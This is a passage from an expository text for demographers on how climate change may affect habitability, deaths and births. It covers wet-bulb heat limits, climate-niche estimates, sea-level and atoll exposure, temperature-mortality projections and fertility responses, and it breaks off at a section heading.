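| Meaning | What researchers map | Places that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| The body can't survive outdoors | Hours above a limit of heat and humidity | The Persian Gulf coast, the Indus valley |
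| The land is lost | Land that is under water or often floods | Atolls, river deltas |
| Livelihoods fail | Harvests, fresh water, paid work | Rain-fed farmland in the Sahel, outlying islands in Micronesia |
| Staying costs more than people will pay | The cost of protection compared with income | Small coastal settlements such as Fairbourne in Wales |

Dubai is on the first map, but its population keeps growing because its residents live in cooled buildings and import most of their food. Fairbourne will never be too hot to survive in, but the authorities plan to stop maintaining its sea defences around the 2050s. In the Sahel, harvests can fail in weather that people can survive.

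### The 35°C wet-bulb limit

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it to keep the body's core near 37°C. Skeptical Science's *Heat stress* explains that the body keeps the skin at about 35°C so that heat flows outwards from the core. When the air is hotter than the skin, only the evaporation of sweat can carry heat away. Sweating can't cool the skin below the wet-bulb temperature, so when that reaches 35°C, for example in air at 40°C with 70% humidity, the core heats up.

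Sherwood and Huber (2010) concluded that nobody could adapt to long exposure to wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C. They found that wet-bulb temperatures never exceeded 31°C in the present climate, and that some regions would begin to pass 35°C with about 7°C of global warming. With 11 to 12°C of warming, the regions passing this limit would include the places where most people live today.

In later models with a full simulation of the oceans, heat passed the limit at lower levels of warming. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that this happened in the Persian Gulf and South Asia at 3 to 4°C of warming, though not every year. That much warming is within the range of the new high-emissions scenario for 2100.

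Weather stations in both regions have already recorded brief episodes near or above 35°C, as *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* reports. Stations can record a local peak that a coarse global dataset averages out, which helps explain why Sherwood and Huber found nothing above 31°C. A short peak is also less dangerous than the six hours of exposure that researchers usually take as the limit.

The limit is a best case. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out that it applies to a healthy adult of average size who is fully used to heat, wears nothing and doesn't move.

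### Laboratory tests of the limit

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested the theory on 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34 and published the results in 2022. Each participant swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then cycled gently or walked slowly in a climate chamber while the researchers raised the heat or the humidity in steps. The researchers recorded the point at which core temperature stopped levelling off and began to climb steadily.

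Every volunteer's core temperature began to rise before the wet-bulb temperature reached 35°C. In warm, humid air, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6°C, which corresponds to 38°C with 57% humidity. In hot, dry air, the wet-bulb limit was only 25 to 28°C. Sweat evaporates quickly in dry air, but the body can produce only a limited amount, and air at 45 or 50°C heats the skin directly. Larry Kenney, who led the work, told Penn State that in humid places concern should start above a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C, even for young, healthy people.

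The 30.6°C figure marks the start of a rise in core temperature, not the point of death. The rise becomes dangerous if it continues for hours. *Why not 35°C?*, by members of the same team, notes that the volunteers were not acclimatized, so residents of hot countries may tolerate slightly more. But a longer test supports a limit below 35°C. In 2025, researchers at the University of Ottawa exposed 12 volunteers to 42°C with 57% humidity, a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C. Their core temperatures kept rising, and many couldn't complete the planned nine hours.

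Researchers use models of the body's heat balance for older people and for conditions too dangerous to test. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates survival limits for young and older adults. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) used a US Army model to find the conditions in which core temperature would stay below about 38°C for six hours.

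| Estimate | Criterion | Limit in humid heat (wet-bulb) | Limit in dry heat (wet-bulb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and Huber | Survival at rest | 35°C | 35°C |
| Penn State trials, young adults | Stable core temperature, light activity | 30–31°C | 25–28°C |
| US Army model | Core temperature below about 38°C, minimal activity | 33°C | 21°C |
| Physiological model, young adults | Survival | 34.1°C | 25.8°C |
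| Physiological model, older adults | Survival | 33.7°C | 21.9°C |

In humid air, most of the gap between theory and experiment comes from physical activity and the stricter criterion. In dry air, even the survival limits are far below 35°C, so a map based on that figure alone misses much of the danger in deserts and dry farmland.

In humid air, age affects how active people can safely be more than whether they can survive. In the physiological model, older adults can safely sustain 2.5 to 3 METs less activity than young adults. One MET is the rate at which a person uses energy at rest, so the difference is roughly the effort of a slow walk. Ageing reduces safe activity more than the projected warming does. A cohort-component projection already gives the number of people at each age, so a demographer can apply different limits to the young and the old.

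### Hours of exposure, work and air conditioning

How long a place stays above a heat limit matters more than whether it passes it. Cottle, Lichter and colleagues studied how long 48 young adults would take to reach a core temperature of 40.2°C, a level associated with heat illness, in *Core temperature responses to compensable versus uncompensable heat stress in young adults*. Starting from 37°C, this takes more than six hours if core temperature rises by half a degree an hour, and about three if it rises by one degree an hour. Someone who can rest in the shade may therefore survive a two-hour peak that would be fatal if it lasted all day.

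Sunlight, clothing and physical work all make it harder for the body to stay cool. A farm labourer can be in danger on a day when someone resting indoors is not, so heat can make outdoor work impossible long before it makes a place impossible to live in. Working at night or at dawn avoids some of the danger, except where the nights are also hot and humid.

In 2023 a team led by Daniel Vecellio compared projected climates with the Penn State limits and found that at 2°C of warming, parts of South Asia, eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa would exceed them for some hours each year. A place that exceeded the limits for twenty hours a year would be above them 0.2% of the time. It would be wrong to call such a place uninhabitable, though those hours could kill people who have no way to cool down.

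Air conditioning lets people live in places that would otherwise be too hot to survive, provided they can pay for it. Outdoor heat still restricts when they can go out, and their main danger is a power cut during a heatwave. Households that can't afford air conditioning face the same heat limit indoors, but a map of heat alone can't distinguish them from households that have it.

A heat limit also can't be used to estimate how many people will die from heat. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that thousands of people died in the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C. Most heat deaths occur on days well within the limits in the table, so estimating them requires an exposure-response function.

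### How researchers derive the climate niche

A second kind of heat map is based on where people live. In ecology, a species' fundamental niche is the range of conditions its body can tolerate, and its realized niche is the part of that range it occupies. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) explains that competition, predators and the climates available on Earth make the realized niche smaller than the fundamental one.

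Xu, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the human climate niche*, measured the realized niche and argued that it reflects fundamental limits. They calculated the average population density at each mean annual temperature and fitted a curve combining two bell shapes. The main peak was at about 11 to 15°C, and a smaller one, at about 20 to 25°C, came mostly from the Indian monsoon region. Reconstructions of where people lived 500 and 6,000 years ago gave roughly the same temperatures.

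They then applied the curve to 2070. If nobody moved, with very high emissions and the fast-growing population of SSP3, 3.5 billion people would live where the annual mean temperature is at least 29°C. Such heat now occurs on 0.8% of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara.

Lenton, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming*, refitted the curve to the population of 1980, because growth since then has been fastest in hot places. They counted the people affected in three ways:

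- **Unprecedented heat:** people living where the annual mean is at least 29°C.
- **Outside the niche from warming:** the number who would have to live elsewhere for humanity to keep its old distribution across temperatures.
- **Outside the niche from warming and population growth:** the same calculation, including the faster growth of population in hot places.

The table gives their results for a fixed population of 9.5 billion, the SSP2 figure for 2070.

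| Global warming | Unprecedented heat | Outside, from warming | Outside, from warming and population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.4 billion (5%) | 1.3 billion (14%) | 2.7 billion (28%) |
| 2.7°C | 2.1 billion (22%) | 2.8 billion (29%) | 3.7 billion (39%) |
| 3.6°C | 3.3 billion (34%) | 3.7 billion (39%) | 4.5 billion (48%) |
| 4.4°C | 4.2 billion (45%) | 4.5 billion (47%) | 5.3 billion (55%) |

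At 2.7°C of warming, more than 600 million of the people exposed to unprecedented heat would live in India and more than 300 million in Nigeria. Places with an annual mean of 29°C now average more than 75 days a year above 40°C, so the heat in this column is severe.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. Lenton and colleagues call the last one an upper estimate. The middle one includes some people whose climate would still be mild, because the fitted curve dips between its two peaks, at 19 to 24°C, where many places are dry and thinly populated. If a town warms from 13°C to 20°C, it moves towards the dip and its residents are added to the count, although plenty of people live comfortably at 20°C.

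### Does the niche show where people can live?

Xu and colleagues give three reasons to think that temperature causes the pattern. About half the world's people depend on small farms, where heat makes physical work harder. High temperatures also affect mood, behaviour and thinking. A study of 166 countries found that economic output was highest at an annual mean of about 13°C, close to the main peak in population. These are good reasons to expect heat to make places poorer, but people can still live where output is below its maximum.

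History also explains part of the pattern. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature*, points out that several large river deltas lie in the two temperature zones and have long attracted settlers. Farming explains another part. Lenton and colleagues describe the niche as largely that of people who depend on farming, and expect that of hunter-gatherers to be broader. If crops set the limit, imported food and other kinds of work can loosen it.

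*Demographic Amplification of Climate Change Experienced by the Contiguous United States Population* found that the average temperature US residents lived in rose by more than 1.5°C between 1920 and 2000. Climate change accounted for only 0.24°C of that. The rest came from faster population growth in the warm south, at a time when air conditioning was spreading. This shows that a rich population can shift towards hotter places, but the temperatures were still moderate by world standards, so it does not show how hot those places can be.

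In *The climate niche of Homo Sapiens*, Tol (2024) objects that the method of Xu and colleagues classes a thriving city like Singapore as unliveable, because it already places the 10% of people living in the most extreme climates outside the niche. Tol instead counts every climate in which people live permanently as habitable. On that definition, a further 2°C of warming, or about 3°C in total, would expose some 200 million people to unprecedented heat.

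That is about a tenth of the 2.1 billion that Lenton and colleagues find at 2.7°C, although both use similar data. Part of the difference arises because Tol holds population constant, but more of it comes from how the limit is defined. Many people live in places only slightly cooler than the hottest inhabited ones, so moving the limit by a degree or two greatly changes the count.

Tol's definition probably makes the count too low. A few thousand people living in the hottest inhabited place don't show that a hundred million farmers could do the same. Tol also finds that population density falls very quickly at the hot end, even after allowing for the lack of anywhere hotter to live. Farmers have extended the range of climates in which they grow crops by only about 1°C per thousand years, far more slowly than the climate is now warming.

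In *There is no human climate niche*, Selby, Hulme and Cramer (2024) reject the whole idea as determinist because it treats climate as deciding how societies fare. That goes too far if it implies that heat sets no constraint, but their criticism of forecasts based on the niche is sound. Lenton and colleagues estimate that warming had already put 624 million people outside the niche by about 2010, yet the places where they live have not emptied. The counts are best used to show how many people would need cooling, different crops or different work.

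### Land below the tide line

Estimates of exposure to the sea combine a projected water level with maps of land height and population. For years, most global studies took land height from a radar survey that NASA made from the Space Shuttle in 2000. The radar often measured treetops and roofs instead of the ground, which made coasts look about 2 metres too high on average, an error larger than most projections of sea-level rise this century.

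In 2019 Scott Kulp and Benjamin Strauss used a neural network to correct the land heights on the map. They found that 190 million people now live on land that will be below the high-tide line in 2100 if emissions are low, about three times the figure from the uncorrected map. The difference came from the corrected heights, so a demographer who compares an old exposure count with a new one can easily mistake better data for a worsening climate.

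The corrected map also showed that 110 million people already live below today's high-tide line, so sea-level rise itself adds 80 million of the 190 million. Dikes, walls and pumps keep most of the land where the 110 million live dry, including parts of the Netherlands more than 5 metres below sea level. Many of the additional 80 million could stay behind defences too. People may also abandon land above the tide line because storms flood it repeatedly or salt gets into the wells.

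Counts also depend on which water level the researcher chooses. Kulp and Strauss found up to 630 million people on land that, under high emissions, would be below the level of a flood expected once a year in 2100. Most of that land would be dry on most days, but journalists sometimes report such figures as the number of people whose homes will be under water.

In many deltas the land is also sinking, mainly because people pump groundwater and because dams and dikes keep out the mud that used to build it up. In 2021 a team led by Robert Nicholls estimated that the average coastal resident experiences a relative sea-level rise of 8 to 10 millimetres a year, three to four times the average along the world's coasts. Cities can slow the sinking without cutting emissions, as Tokyo did by restricting pumping.

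The range of possible sea levels is much wider after 2100. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a rise by 2300 of 0.3 to 3.1 metres under low emissions and 1.7 to 6.8 metres under very high emissions, and a larger rise can't be ruled out. A country that can afford defences against a one-metre rise may not be able to afford them against five metres, so today's ratio of exposed people to abandoned land is a poor guide to the ratio in the 23rd century.

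### Atolls

Atolls are rings of coral reef with low islands on them, often only about 2 metres above the sea. Waves break on the reef and lose much of their energy before they reach the shore. As the sea rises, the water over the reef deepens and larger waves reach the shore. When they wash over an island, salt water seeps into the thin layer of fresh groundwater that supplies its wells.

*Most atolls will be uninhabitable by the mid-21st century* (Storlazzi, Gingerich and colleagues, 2018) argues that atolls would become uninhabitable long before they were under water. The University of Hawaii (2018), whose researchers took part in the study, gives 2030 to 2060 as the period when flooding would frequently damage buildings and irreversibly spoil the fresh water. The team modelled one island, Roi-Namur in the Marshall Islands, and treated it as typical of atolls elsewhere. Desalination can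 replace wells, as it has in the capital of the Maldives, but a remote island with a few hundred residents may not be able to pay for it.

In December 2026, Tessa Möller of IIASA and colleagues published a much larger study, covering 162 atolls in 12 countries (Keating 2026, *Sea level rise*). They found that even with very low emissions, 17% of the land that was safe between 1995 and 2014 would become exposed to the sea by 2050, and 35% by 2100. Each centimetre of global sea-level rise exposes roughly another 1%. "Exposed" includes land that waves flood only occasionally, so the study doesn't predict that a third of the land will be under water.

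*Loss of safe land on atolls highlights need for immediate emissions reductions* (Möller, Martyr-Koller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that 58% of atoll land would still be safe in 2150 under very low emissions and 51% under intermediate emissions. The difference is small because the sea responds slowly, so atoll countries will need protection whatever happens to emissions.

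Other researchers dispute the assumption that the islands will keep their present shape. The waves that flood an island also leave sand and broken coral on it, which can raise the surface. *Atoll Islands Have Secret Superpowers Against Sea-Level Rise* (2026), an article for young readers, says that islands can move and grow taller with the sea if people keep the reefs healthy and leave the islands room to change. In 2018 a team led by Paul Kench found that Tuvalu's land area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014, while the sea was rising. But an island can gain area without gaining height, and waves that raise the ground by burying it in gravel do little to help people who have houses there.

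Countries can also raise land themselves. The Maldives built Hulhumalé, an artificial island about 2 metres above sea level, to house people from its crowded capital. *Artificial Island Development as a Climate Change Adaptation Measure for Atoll Countries* (Nakayama, Kunitake and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such islands could let people stay in their homelands, but only with international finance over many years.

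The Maldives, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu have about 700,000 people between them, less than 0.01% of the world's population. Whether they remain habitable makes no visible difference to a world projection, but it could determine whether a projection for Tuvalu includes any residents in 2150.

### Failed livelihoods and the cost of staying

People can lose their livelihoods even where the land is not flooded and the heat is survivable. On the outer atolls of the Federated States of Micronesia, more people have moved to the main island as erosion and salty water have added to the problems of few jobs and poor public services. Boas, Sterly and colleagues (2025), in *Climate-induced redistribution of people is not inevitable*, use this case to argue that habitability depends on policy and money as well as climate. They object to researchers declaring places uninhabitable without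 consulting the residents.

Declaring a place uninhabitable can help to make it so. Officials in the Marshall Islands told researchers that donors already hesitate to pay for ambitious defences because they fear the islands will be lost anyway. In Costa Rica, the government declared villages uninhabitable and asked families to leave, which cut the villages off from public funds for adaptation. Most of the families stayed, with less protection. A demographer who projected that nobody would live in those villages would have been wrong about where the people were and would have missed the greater danger they faced.

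Boas and colleagues want residents to lead decisions about whether to leave, but a demographer can't use this principle to predict what residents will choose. Surveys in areas under climate stress find that people generally want to stay, but their wishes may change after a third flood or when the school closes.

### From exposure to a population number

A habitability map gives exposure: the number of people who would face a given condition if they stayed where the projection puts them. To turn exposure into population, a demographer has to add an assumption about how many will adapt and stay, how many will move and how many will die:

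people remaining = people exposed − people who leave − additional deaths

Suppose a map shows 1 million people in a district exposed to dangerous heat in 2070. If most homes have reliable cooling, perhaps 49,000 people leave, 1,000 die, and 950,000 remain. If few homes have it and farm work becomes impossible, 590,000 might leave, 10,000 die, and 400,000 remain, even though the number exposed is the same. If everyone who leaves settles elsewhere in the country, the national population falls by 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, before counting any change in births.

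Subtracting the whole million from the national population, or treating the district's carrying capacity as zero, would wrongly assume that everyone exposed either dies or emigrates. The shares should also differ between SSPs, since a household in the richer world of SSP5 is much more likely to have air conditioning or be protected by a sea wall than one in SSP3.

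## Estimating the effects on deaths and births

Most heat deaths occur in conditions well within the body's physical limits, so researchers estimate them by comparing how many people die at different temperatures. They study births in a similar way, but the results are harder to interpret because a couple who don't conceive in a hot summer may still have the child a year later.

### How deaths vary with temperature

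Epidemiologists usually estimate the exposure-response function from daily records. They compare the number of deaths in a city each day, over a decade or more, with the temperature on that day and the days before. They allow for the season, the day of the week and slow changes in the population, so that they compare a hot July day with an ordinary July day. Heat kills mostly within days, but the effect of cold can last three to four weeks (*Spatial and sociodemographic heterogeneities in climate-related mortality*, 2026), so they also have to follow deaths for several weeks.

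Economists more often use yearly death rates. They count the days at each temperature in a district and test whether its death rate is higher in years with more hot or cold days. Yearly records exist for many places that have no daily ones. Yearly rates also leave out deaths that heat brings forward by only a few weeks, because fewer deaths in September offset the extra deaths in July.

With either method the curve is usually U-shaped, with the lowest risk of death at a mild temperature. Heat makes the heart pump more blood to the skin, and sweating dehydrates the body. Cold narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure, and respiratory infections spread more easily in winter. Warming therefore causes more deaths from heat and fewer from cold, so total deaths can rise or fall.

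An invented city shows how. It has 100 deaths on a day at the ideal temperature, and more on colder or hotter days.

| Average temperature of the day | Extra deaths per day | Days a year now | Days a year after warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5°C | 12 | 60 | 35 |
| 5–20°C | 4 | 180 | 170 |
| 20–26°C | 0 | 110 | 125 |
| Above 26°C | 10 | 15 | 35 |

Cold now causes 1,440 deaths a year in this city and heat causes 150. After warming, cold causes 1,100 and heat 350, so the city has 140 fewer deaths a year. But if another 25 mild days became hot, heat would cause 600 deaths and the total would be 110 higher than today. The effect of warming on total deaths depends on how much cold deaths fall and heat deaths rise. Some people argue that warming must save lives because cold kills more people today, but cold starts out killing almost ten times as many people as heat in both cases, and in the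 second case total deaths rise.

Cold kills more people than heat almost everywhere. Burke, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, used records of nearly 500 million deaths from 115 countries and territories. They attribute between 3% and 15% of deaths to heat and cold, depending on the country, and find that cold usually kills more people even in poorer tropical countries. Monash University's *Study of more than 46m deaths globally* puts the share at 4.4% across ten countries and territories. These percentages compare the real climate with one that stays at the safest temperature all year, which doesn't exist anywhere. They are far larger than the change in deaths that a few degrees of warming could cause.

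### Projections for the whole world

In 2022 a team led by the economist Tamma Carleton published a projection of how climate change would affect deaths in about 24,000 regions covering the world. The team used yearly death records from districts in 40 countries, which together have about 38% of the world's people, to estimate how temperature affects death rates among children under five, people aged 5 to 64 and older people. To cover the remaining countries, they let the effect vary with income and the usual temperature. Hultgren and colleagues later used the same approach for crops. Carleton's team found that both hot and cold days were less deadly in richer places, and that hot days were also less deadly where people were used to them.

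Their main estimate is that climate change would cause 73 more deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2100. If incomes and people's responses to heat stayed as they are now, the figure would be 221. Income growth alone reduces it to 104, and adaptation to a hotter climate reduces it further to 73. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be 7.3 million deaths a year, or roughly 6% of the deaths the UN projects for 2100.

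The estimate of 73 deaths is based on RCP8.5, the predecessor of the retired highest emissions scenario, and the slow income growth of SSP3. The team also calculated a broader measure that includes the cost of adapting, converted into an equivalent number of deaths. This measure is 85 per 100,000 under high emissions and 14 under a moderate scenario with somewhat less warming than the new medium scenario. The figure of 14 is the better starting point for a projection based on current policies.

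The world average combines large losses in some places with large gains in others. Under high emissions, the broader measure shows Accra losing the equivalent of about 160 lives per 100,000 people a year and Oslo gaining the equivalent of about 230.

Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026), in *Human Health*, apply the same model to a more likely future, in which warming reaches about 2.1°C in 2050 and is on course for 3°C in 2100. They use the population and incomes of SSP2. The table gives some of their results, compared with the average for 2001 to 2010.

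| Place | Change in deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Niger | +68 |
| Burkina Faso | +60 |
| Djibouti | +55 |
| Pakistan | +51 |
| Kuwait | +25 |
| World | +1.4 |
| La Paz, Bolivia | −17 |
| Finland, Norway and Sweden | More than 70 fewer |

Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, so the gap between them comes largely from income. In Pakistan, with about 370 million people in 2050, the increase in the death rate would mean roughly 190,000 more deaths a year. Differences within a country can be just as wide, and a national average would hide them. In south-eastern Bolivia the death rate rises by 30 per 100,000, while in La Paz it falls by 17.

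Grover-Kopec and colleagues estimate a less than 10% chance that the worst-affected countries avoid an increase, and a 10% to 25% chance that the increase is double their central figure. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the numbers because it barely changes with the emissions scenario.

Their totals don't match their death rates. They report about 391,000 more deaths a year in poorer countries and 39,000 more in richer ones, or 430,000 altogether. But an increase of 1.4 deaths per 100,000 people in a world of 9.2 billion is only about 130,000 deaths a year. They also report that the death rate in high-income countries falls, so the 39,000 can't be a net figure for richer countries as a whole. A demographer can avoid the problem by using the net rate for each country.

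### Disagreement over Europe and over income

Grover-Kopec and colleagues expect death rates to fall in most European countries by 2050, because milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*, which covers 854 European urban areas, finds the opposite for most of them. If people don't adapt to heat, in every scenario heat deaths rise by more than cold deaths fall. In the scenario with the least action on emissions, there are a net 2.3 million additional deaths from 2015 to 2099, or about 28,000 a year. The 95% range is wide, from 0.3 to 4.8 million. Even if the risk from heat were halved, deaths would still increase overall.

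The studies disagree partly because they cover different places and periods. The 2.3 million estimate covers cities, which are hotter than the countryside around them, and includes the second half of the century, when hot days become much more common. Both studies expect northern Europe to do better than the Mediterranean. For a country like Germany or France, where the two effects nearly cancel, a demographer should allow for either a net rise or a net fall in deaths.

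The effect of income matters more for the world total. Without income growth, Grover-Kopec and colleagues' world average for 2050 would be 10.7 additional deaths per 100,000 instead of 1.4. Yet Burke and colleagues find that richer areas within a country aren't consistently less vulnerable to heat and cold. If growth protects people less than the model assumes, most of the projected reduction in deaths disappears. Money may help mainly when governments and households spend it on protection such as cooling, insulation and hospitals.

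In France, the risk fell quickly once society responded. About 15,000 people died in the heatwave of August 2003, after which the government set up heat warnings and plans to check on older people. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* estimates the effect of the same weather pattern in a world 1.5°C warmer than before industrialization. It would kill 26,842 people under the old relation between temperature and deaths, but 6,192, or 77% fewer, under the relation observed since 2003. Even then, daily deaths would rise by 38% at the peak. France was already rich in 2003, so the shock and the policies that followed probably reduced the risk more than income growth did. Poorer countries could adopt some of the same measures, but it would be optimistic to assume that all of them will.

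### Bressler's model of deaths from emissions

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added temperature deaths to DICE, a widely used model that links the world economy to emissions and warming. The model starts with the UN's 2019 birth and death rates and raises the death rate as the world warms:

population next period = population × [1 + birth rate − death rate × (1 + climate increase)]

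The increase in the death rate from climate change depends on the global temperature and its square, so it grows faster as the world warms. Bressler screened 100 studies, chose three that covered nearly the whole world and fitted a curve to their results. Below 2°C of warming, the curve implies around 100,000 additional deaths a year. At 4.1°C, it implies a 3.8% higher global death rate, or 4.6 million additional deaths a year.

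The estimated total from 2020 to 2100 is 83 million deaths from climate change if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if warming stops at 2.4°C. Even in the new high scenario, the central estimate of warming for 2100 is well below 4.1°C, so the often-quoted 83 million is too high for a projection based on current policies.

Bressler also estimated the deaths caused by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. In the 4.1°C case, the estimate is 0.000226 deaths, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. On the 2.4°C path, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause one death, because additional warming does less harm in a cooler world. The low end of the range is negative, meaning emissions could save lives on balance.

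The figure is for deaths caused by one more tonne on top of everything else the world emits, so it can't be multiplied by a year's emissions to estimate the deaths they cause. Multiplying it by the roughly 40 billion tonnes emitted in 2020 gives 9 million deaths from that year's emissions alone, more than a tenth of the total for the century. This is too high because it treats every tonne as if it did as much damage as the last and most harmful one.

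Bressler warns that the model does not project how climate change will affect population size. It uses the UN's birth rates unchanged, because the research on fertility didn't show whether climate change would raise or lower them. The model also leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods.

The equation also has no age groups, which is another reason not to use it as a population projection. It subtracts each death from the total population and applies the same birth rate to the survivors, so the death of a woman of 85 reduces later births as much as the death of a girl of 5.

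The model is also less independent of the other estimates than it looks, because one of the three studies behind its curve was an earlier version of the work by Carleton's team. Another, by the World Health Organization, counted only heat deaths, and the third did not account for adaptation.

### Converting deaths into missing people

A person who dies ten years early is missing from the population for ten years. If climate change causes a steady number of additional deaths each year, then before counting any effect on births:

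missing people = additional deaths per year × average years lost per death

If there are 1 million additional deaths a year and each person would otherwise have died about five weeks later, the population at any time is only 100,000 smaller. If each loses ten years, it is eventually 10 million smaller. If the victims are small children who would have lived another 60 years, the shortfall eventually reaches 60 million, not counting the children they would have had. Multiplying annual deaths by years lost in the same way, Bressler's 4.6 million deaths a year would leave the world's population at most 46 million smaller in 2100 if the average loss were ten years. This is much less than the cumulative total of 83 million deaths because many of those people would have died before 2100 anyway.

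A displaced death is one that heat or cold brings forward by only days or weeks. If most temperature deaths were displaced, demographers could ignore them. Our World in Data's *How many people die from extreme temperatures* describes a study of 50 years of British deaths, which found that most people who died from cold would otherwise have lived for more than six months.

In 2017 a team led by Ben Armstrong used data from 278 places in 12 countries to test whether the people killed by heat and cold would have died within a year anyway. They estimated temperature deaths from daily records and then checked how many also appeared in the yearly totals. A result of 1 would mean that all the deaths came at least a year early, and 0 that none did. They found 0.8 for heat and 1.1 for cold, so some heat deaths may have come less than a year early, but most came at least a year early. The method can't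 show how much longer than a year the victims would have lived.

The effect of temperature on deaths depends on age. Andrew Wilson and colleagues reported in 2024 that people under 35 accounted for 75% of recent heat deaths in Mexico, while people aged 50 and over accounted for 96% of cold deaths. Many of the young adults who died from heat probably worked outdoors. Similarly, in Burke and colleagues' data from 115 countries, the safest temperature rises with age, so heat is generally a greater threat to the young and cold to the old.

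Warming can reduce a country's population even if it doesn't change the number of deaths. Suppose that each year it kills 1,000 people aged about 25, who would have lived another 50 years, and saves 1,000 people aged about 80, who live another eight. The net change in deaths is zero, but the population ends up 42,000 smaller, not counting the children the young adults would have had. Studies that report only net deaths leave out the ages of the people killed and saved, which demographers most need to know.

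In 2014 the World Health Organization projected that by 2030 climate change would cause about 38,000 additional heat deaths among older people each year, along with 60,000 additional deaths from malaria and 48,000 from diarrhoea. Malaria and diarrhoea kill mainly young children, so these deaths would reduce the later population much more than the heat deaths, even without counting deaths from undernutrition. The estimates are old, however, and malaria deaths depend heavily on mosquito nets, drugs and vaccines.

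### Allowing for an ageing population

Studies of future heat deaths often combine the effects of a warmer climate and an older population. *Future temperature-related mortality in Latin American cities under climate change* projects that, across 326 cities, the share of deaths due to cold will fall by mid-century, by 0.4 percentage points with low emissions and 1.4 with high emissions. But when the projection includes population change, the rate of cold deaths under low emissions is about 50% higher than today, because many more residents are at an age when cold is dangerous, even though winters are milder.

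*Impact of population aging on future temperature-related mortality* (Chen, de Schrijver and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect. Warming alone reduces cold deaths, but ageing more than offsets the reduction, for a net rise of 0.1% to 0.4%, according to the University of Bern. A cohort-component projection already includes ageing and the deaths it adds, so adding the totals from these studies would count ageing twice. The demographer instead needs results with the population held constant.

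Researchers also disagree about how vulnerable older people will be. Harrington and Otto, in *Underestimated climate risks from population ageing*, argue that treating everyone over 65 as one group understates future risks, because the oldest people are the most vulnerable and their share of the group is growing. Lloyd, Striessnig and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding overestimates of climate risks from population ageing*, argue that using people's current age overstates the risks. They prefer to use remaining life expectancy. By that measure, the vulnerable share of the population grows considerably less. The two measures differ more in poorer countries and in scenarios of sustainable development. Lloyd writes for Science Media Centre Spain that, as far as the team knows, all earlier studies of climate and health used current age.

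A population model can account for both falling death rates and the higher risk at older ages if it applies a percentage increase to the projected death rate at each single age, instead of adding a fixed number of deaths for everyone over 65. Suppose 3% of 75-year-olds die each year now, 2% will do so in 2080, and warming raises the rate by a twentieth. Warming would then add 0.15 percentage points at today's death rate but only 0.10 at the rate for 2080. People aged 90 have a higher death rate, so the same percentage increase adds more percentage points at that age. The method assumes that general improvements in health reduce deaths from heat in the same proportion as other deaths, which may not hold for the very frail.

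### Hot weather and conceptions

In 2018 the economists Alan Barreca, Olivier Deschenes and Melanie Guldi published the best-known study of heat and births, using records from US states between 1931 and 2010. Births fell eight to ten months after days with an average temperature above 27°C, then rose above normal for a few months, so some couples who hadn't conceived in the heat conceived soon afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, each additional hot day reduced births nine months later by 0.4%, and the rebound offset 32% of the loss.

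The timing of the missing births suggested to the researchers that heat reduces births mainly by harming reproductive health, for example by reducing sperm quality, rather than by making couples have less sex. The effect weakened as air conditioning spread.

The 0.4% reduction per hot day applies only to one month's births, so 60 more hot days a year would reduce annual births by 60 × 0.4% ÷ 12, or 2%. After the rebound, the loss is about 1.4%. In a country with 1.6 children per woman, that is a reduction of about 0.02 children per woman, even without any increase in air conditioning. Couples may also make up for some of the remaining loss years later, which a study of monthly births can't detect.

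### Income, farm work and marriage

The effect of climate on births through people's incomes is less certain and could be larger. In 2019 a team led by Gregory Casey examined it with an economic model of how parents choose between having more children and spending more on each one's education. In the model, warming in a tropical country damages farming more than other work. Food becomes scarce and expensive, which draws workers into farming. Education raises earnings less in farming than in other jobs, so parents spend less on schooling and have more children. At higher latitudes the model gives the opposite result, with more education and fewer births.

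If this is right, fertility would rise in the countries where it is already highest. But the result comes from a model of a single mechanism, not from observed births. Trade could also weaken the effect, because a country that imports more food when its harvests fail doesn't need to move workers into farming.

Studies of actual crop failures tend to find fewer births in the short run. In Tanzania, Shamma Alam and Claus Pörtner found that farming households used more contraception after losing crops and delayed pregnancies and births. The fall in births was deliberate, and poorer households responded more strongly. A temporary loss of income can therefore lower births, even though a permanent shift into farming can raise them.

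Marriage customs can also reverse the direction of the effect on births. In 2020 Lucia Corno, Nicole Hildebrandt and Alessandra Voena studied about 400,000 women in sub-Saharan Africa and India. Droughts reduced crop yields by 10% to 15% in both regions, but they raised a girl's yearly chance of marrying before 18 by 3% in sub-Saharan Africa and lowered it by 4% in India. This is because in sub-Saharan Africa the groom's family commonly pays the bride's family, so parents short of money gain by marrying off a daughter early. In India the bride's family usually pays, so they gain by waiting. First births moved in the same direction as marriages.

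These percentages are relative changes in a yearly chance, so a 3% rise would change a 5% chance of marrying to 5.15%. The effect of one drought is small, but it shows that applying a single fertility response to all poor countries would get even the direction wrong in some of them.

### Child deaths, schooling and worry about the future

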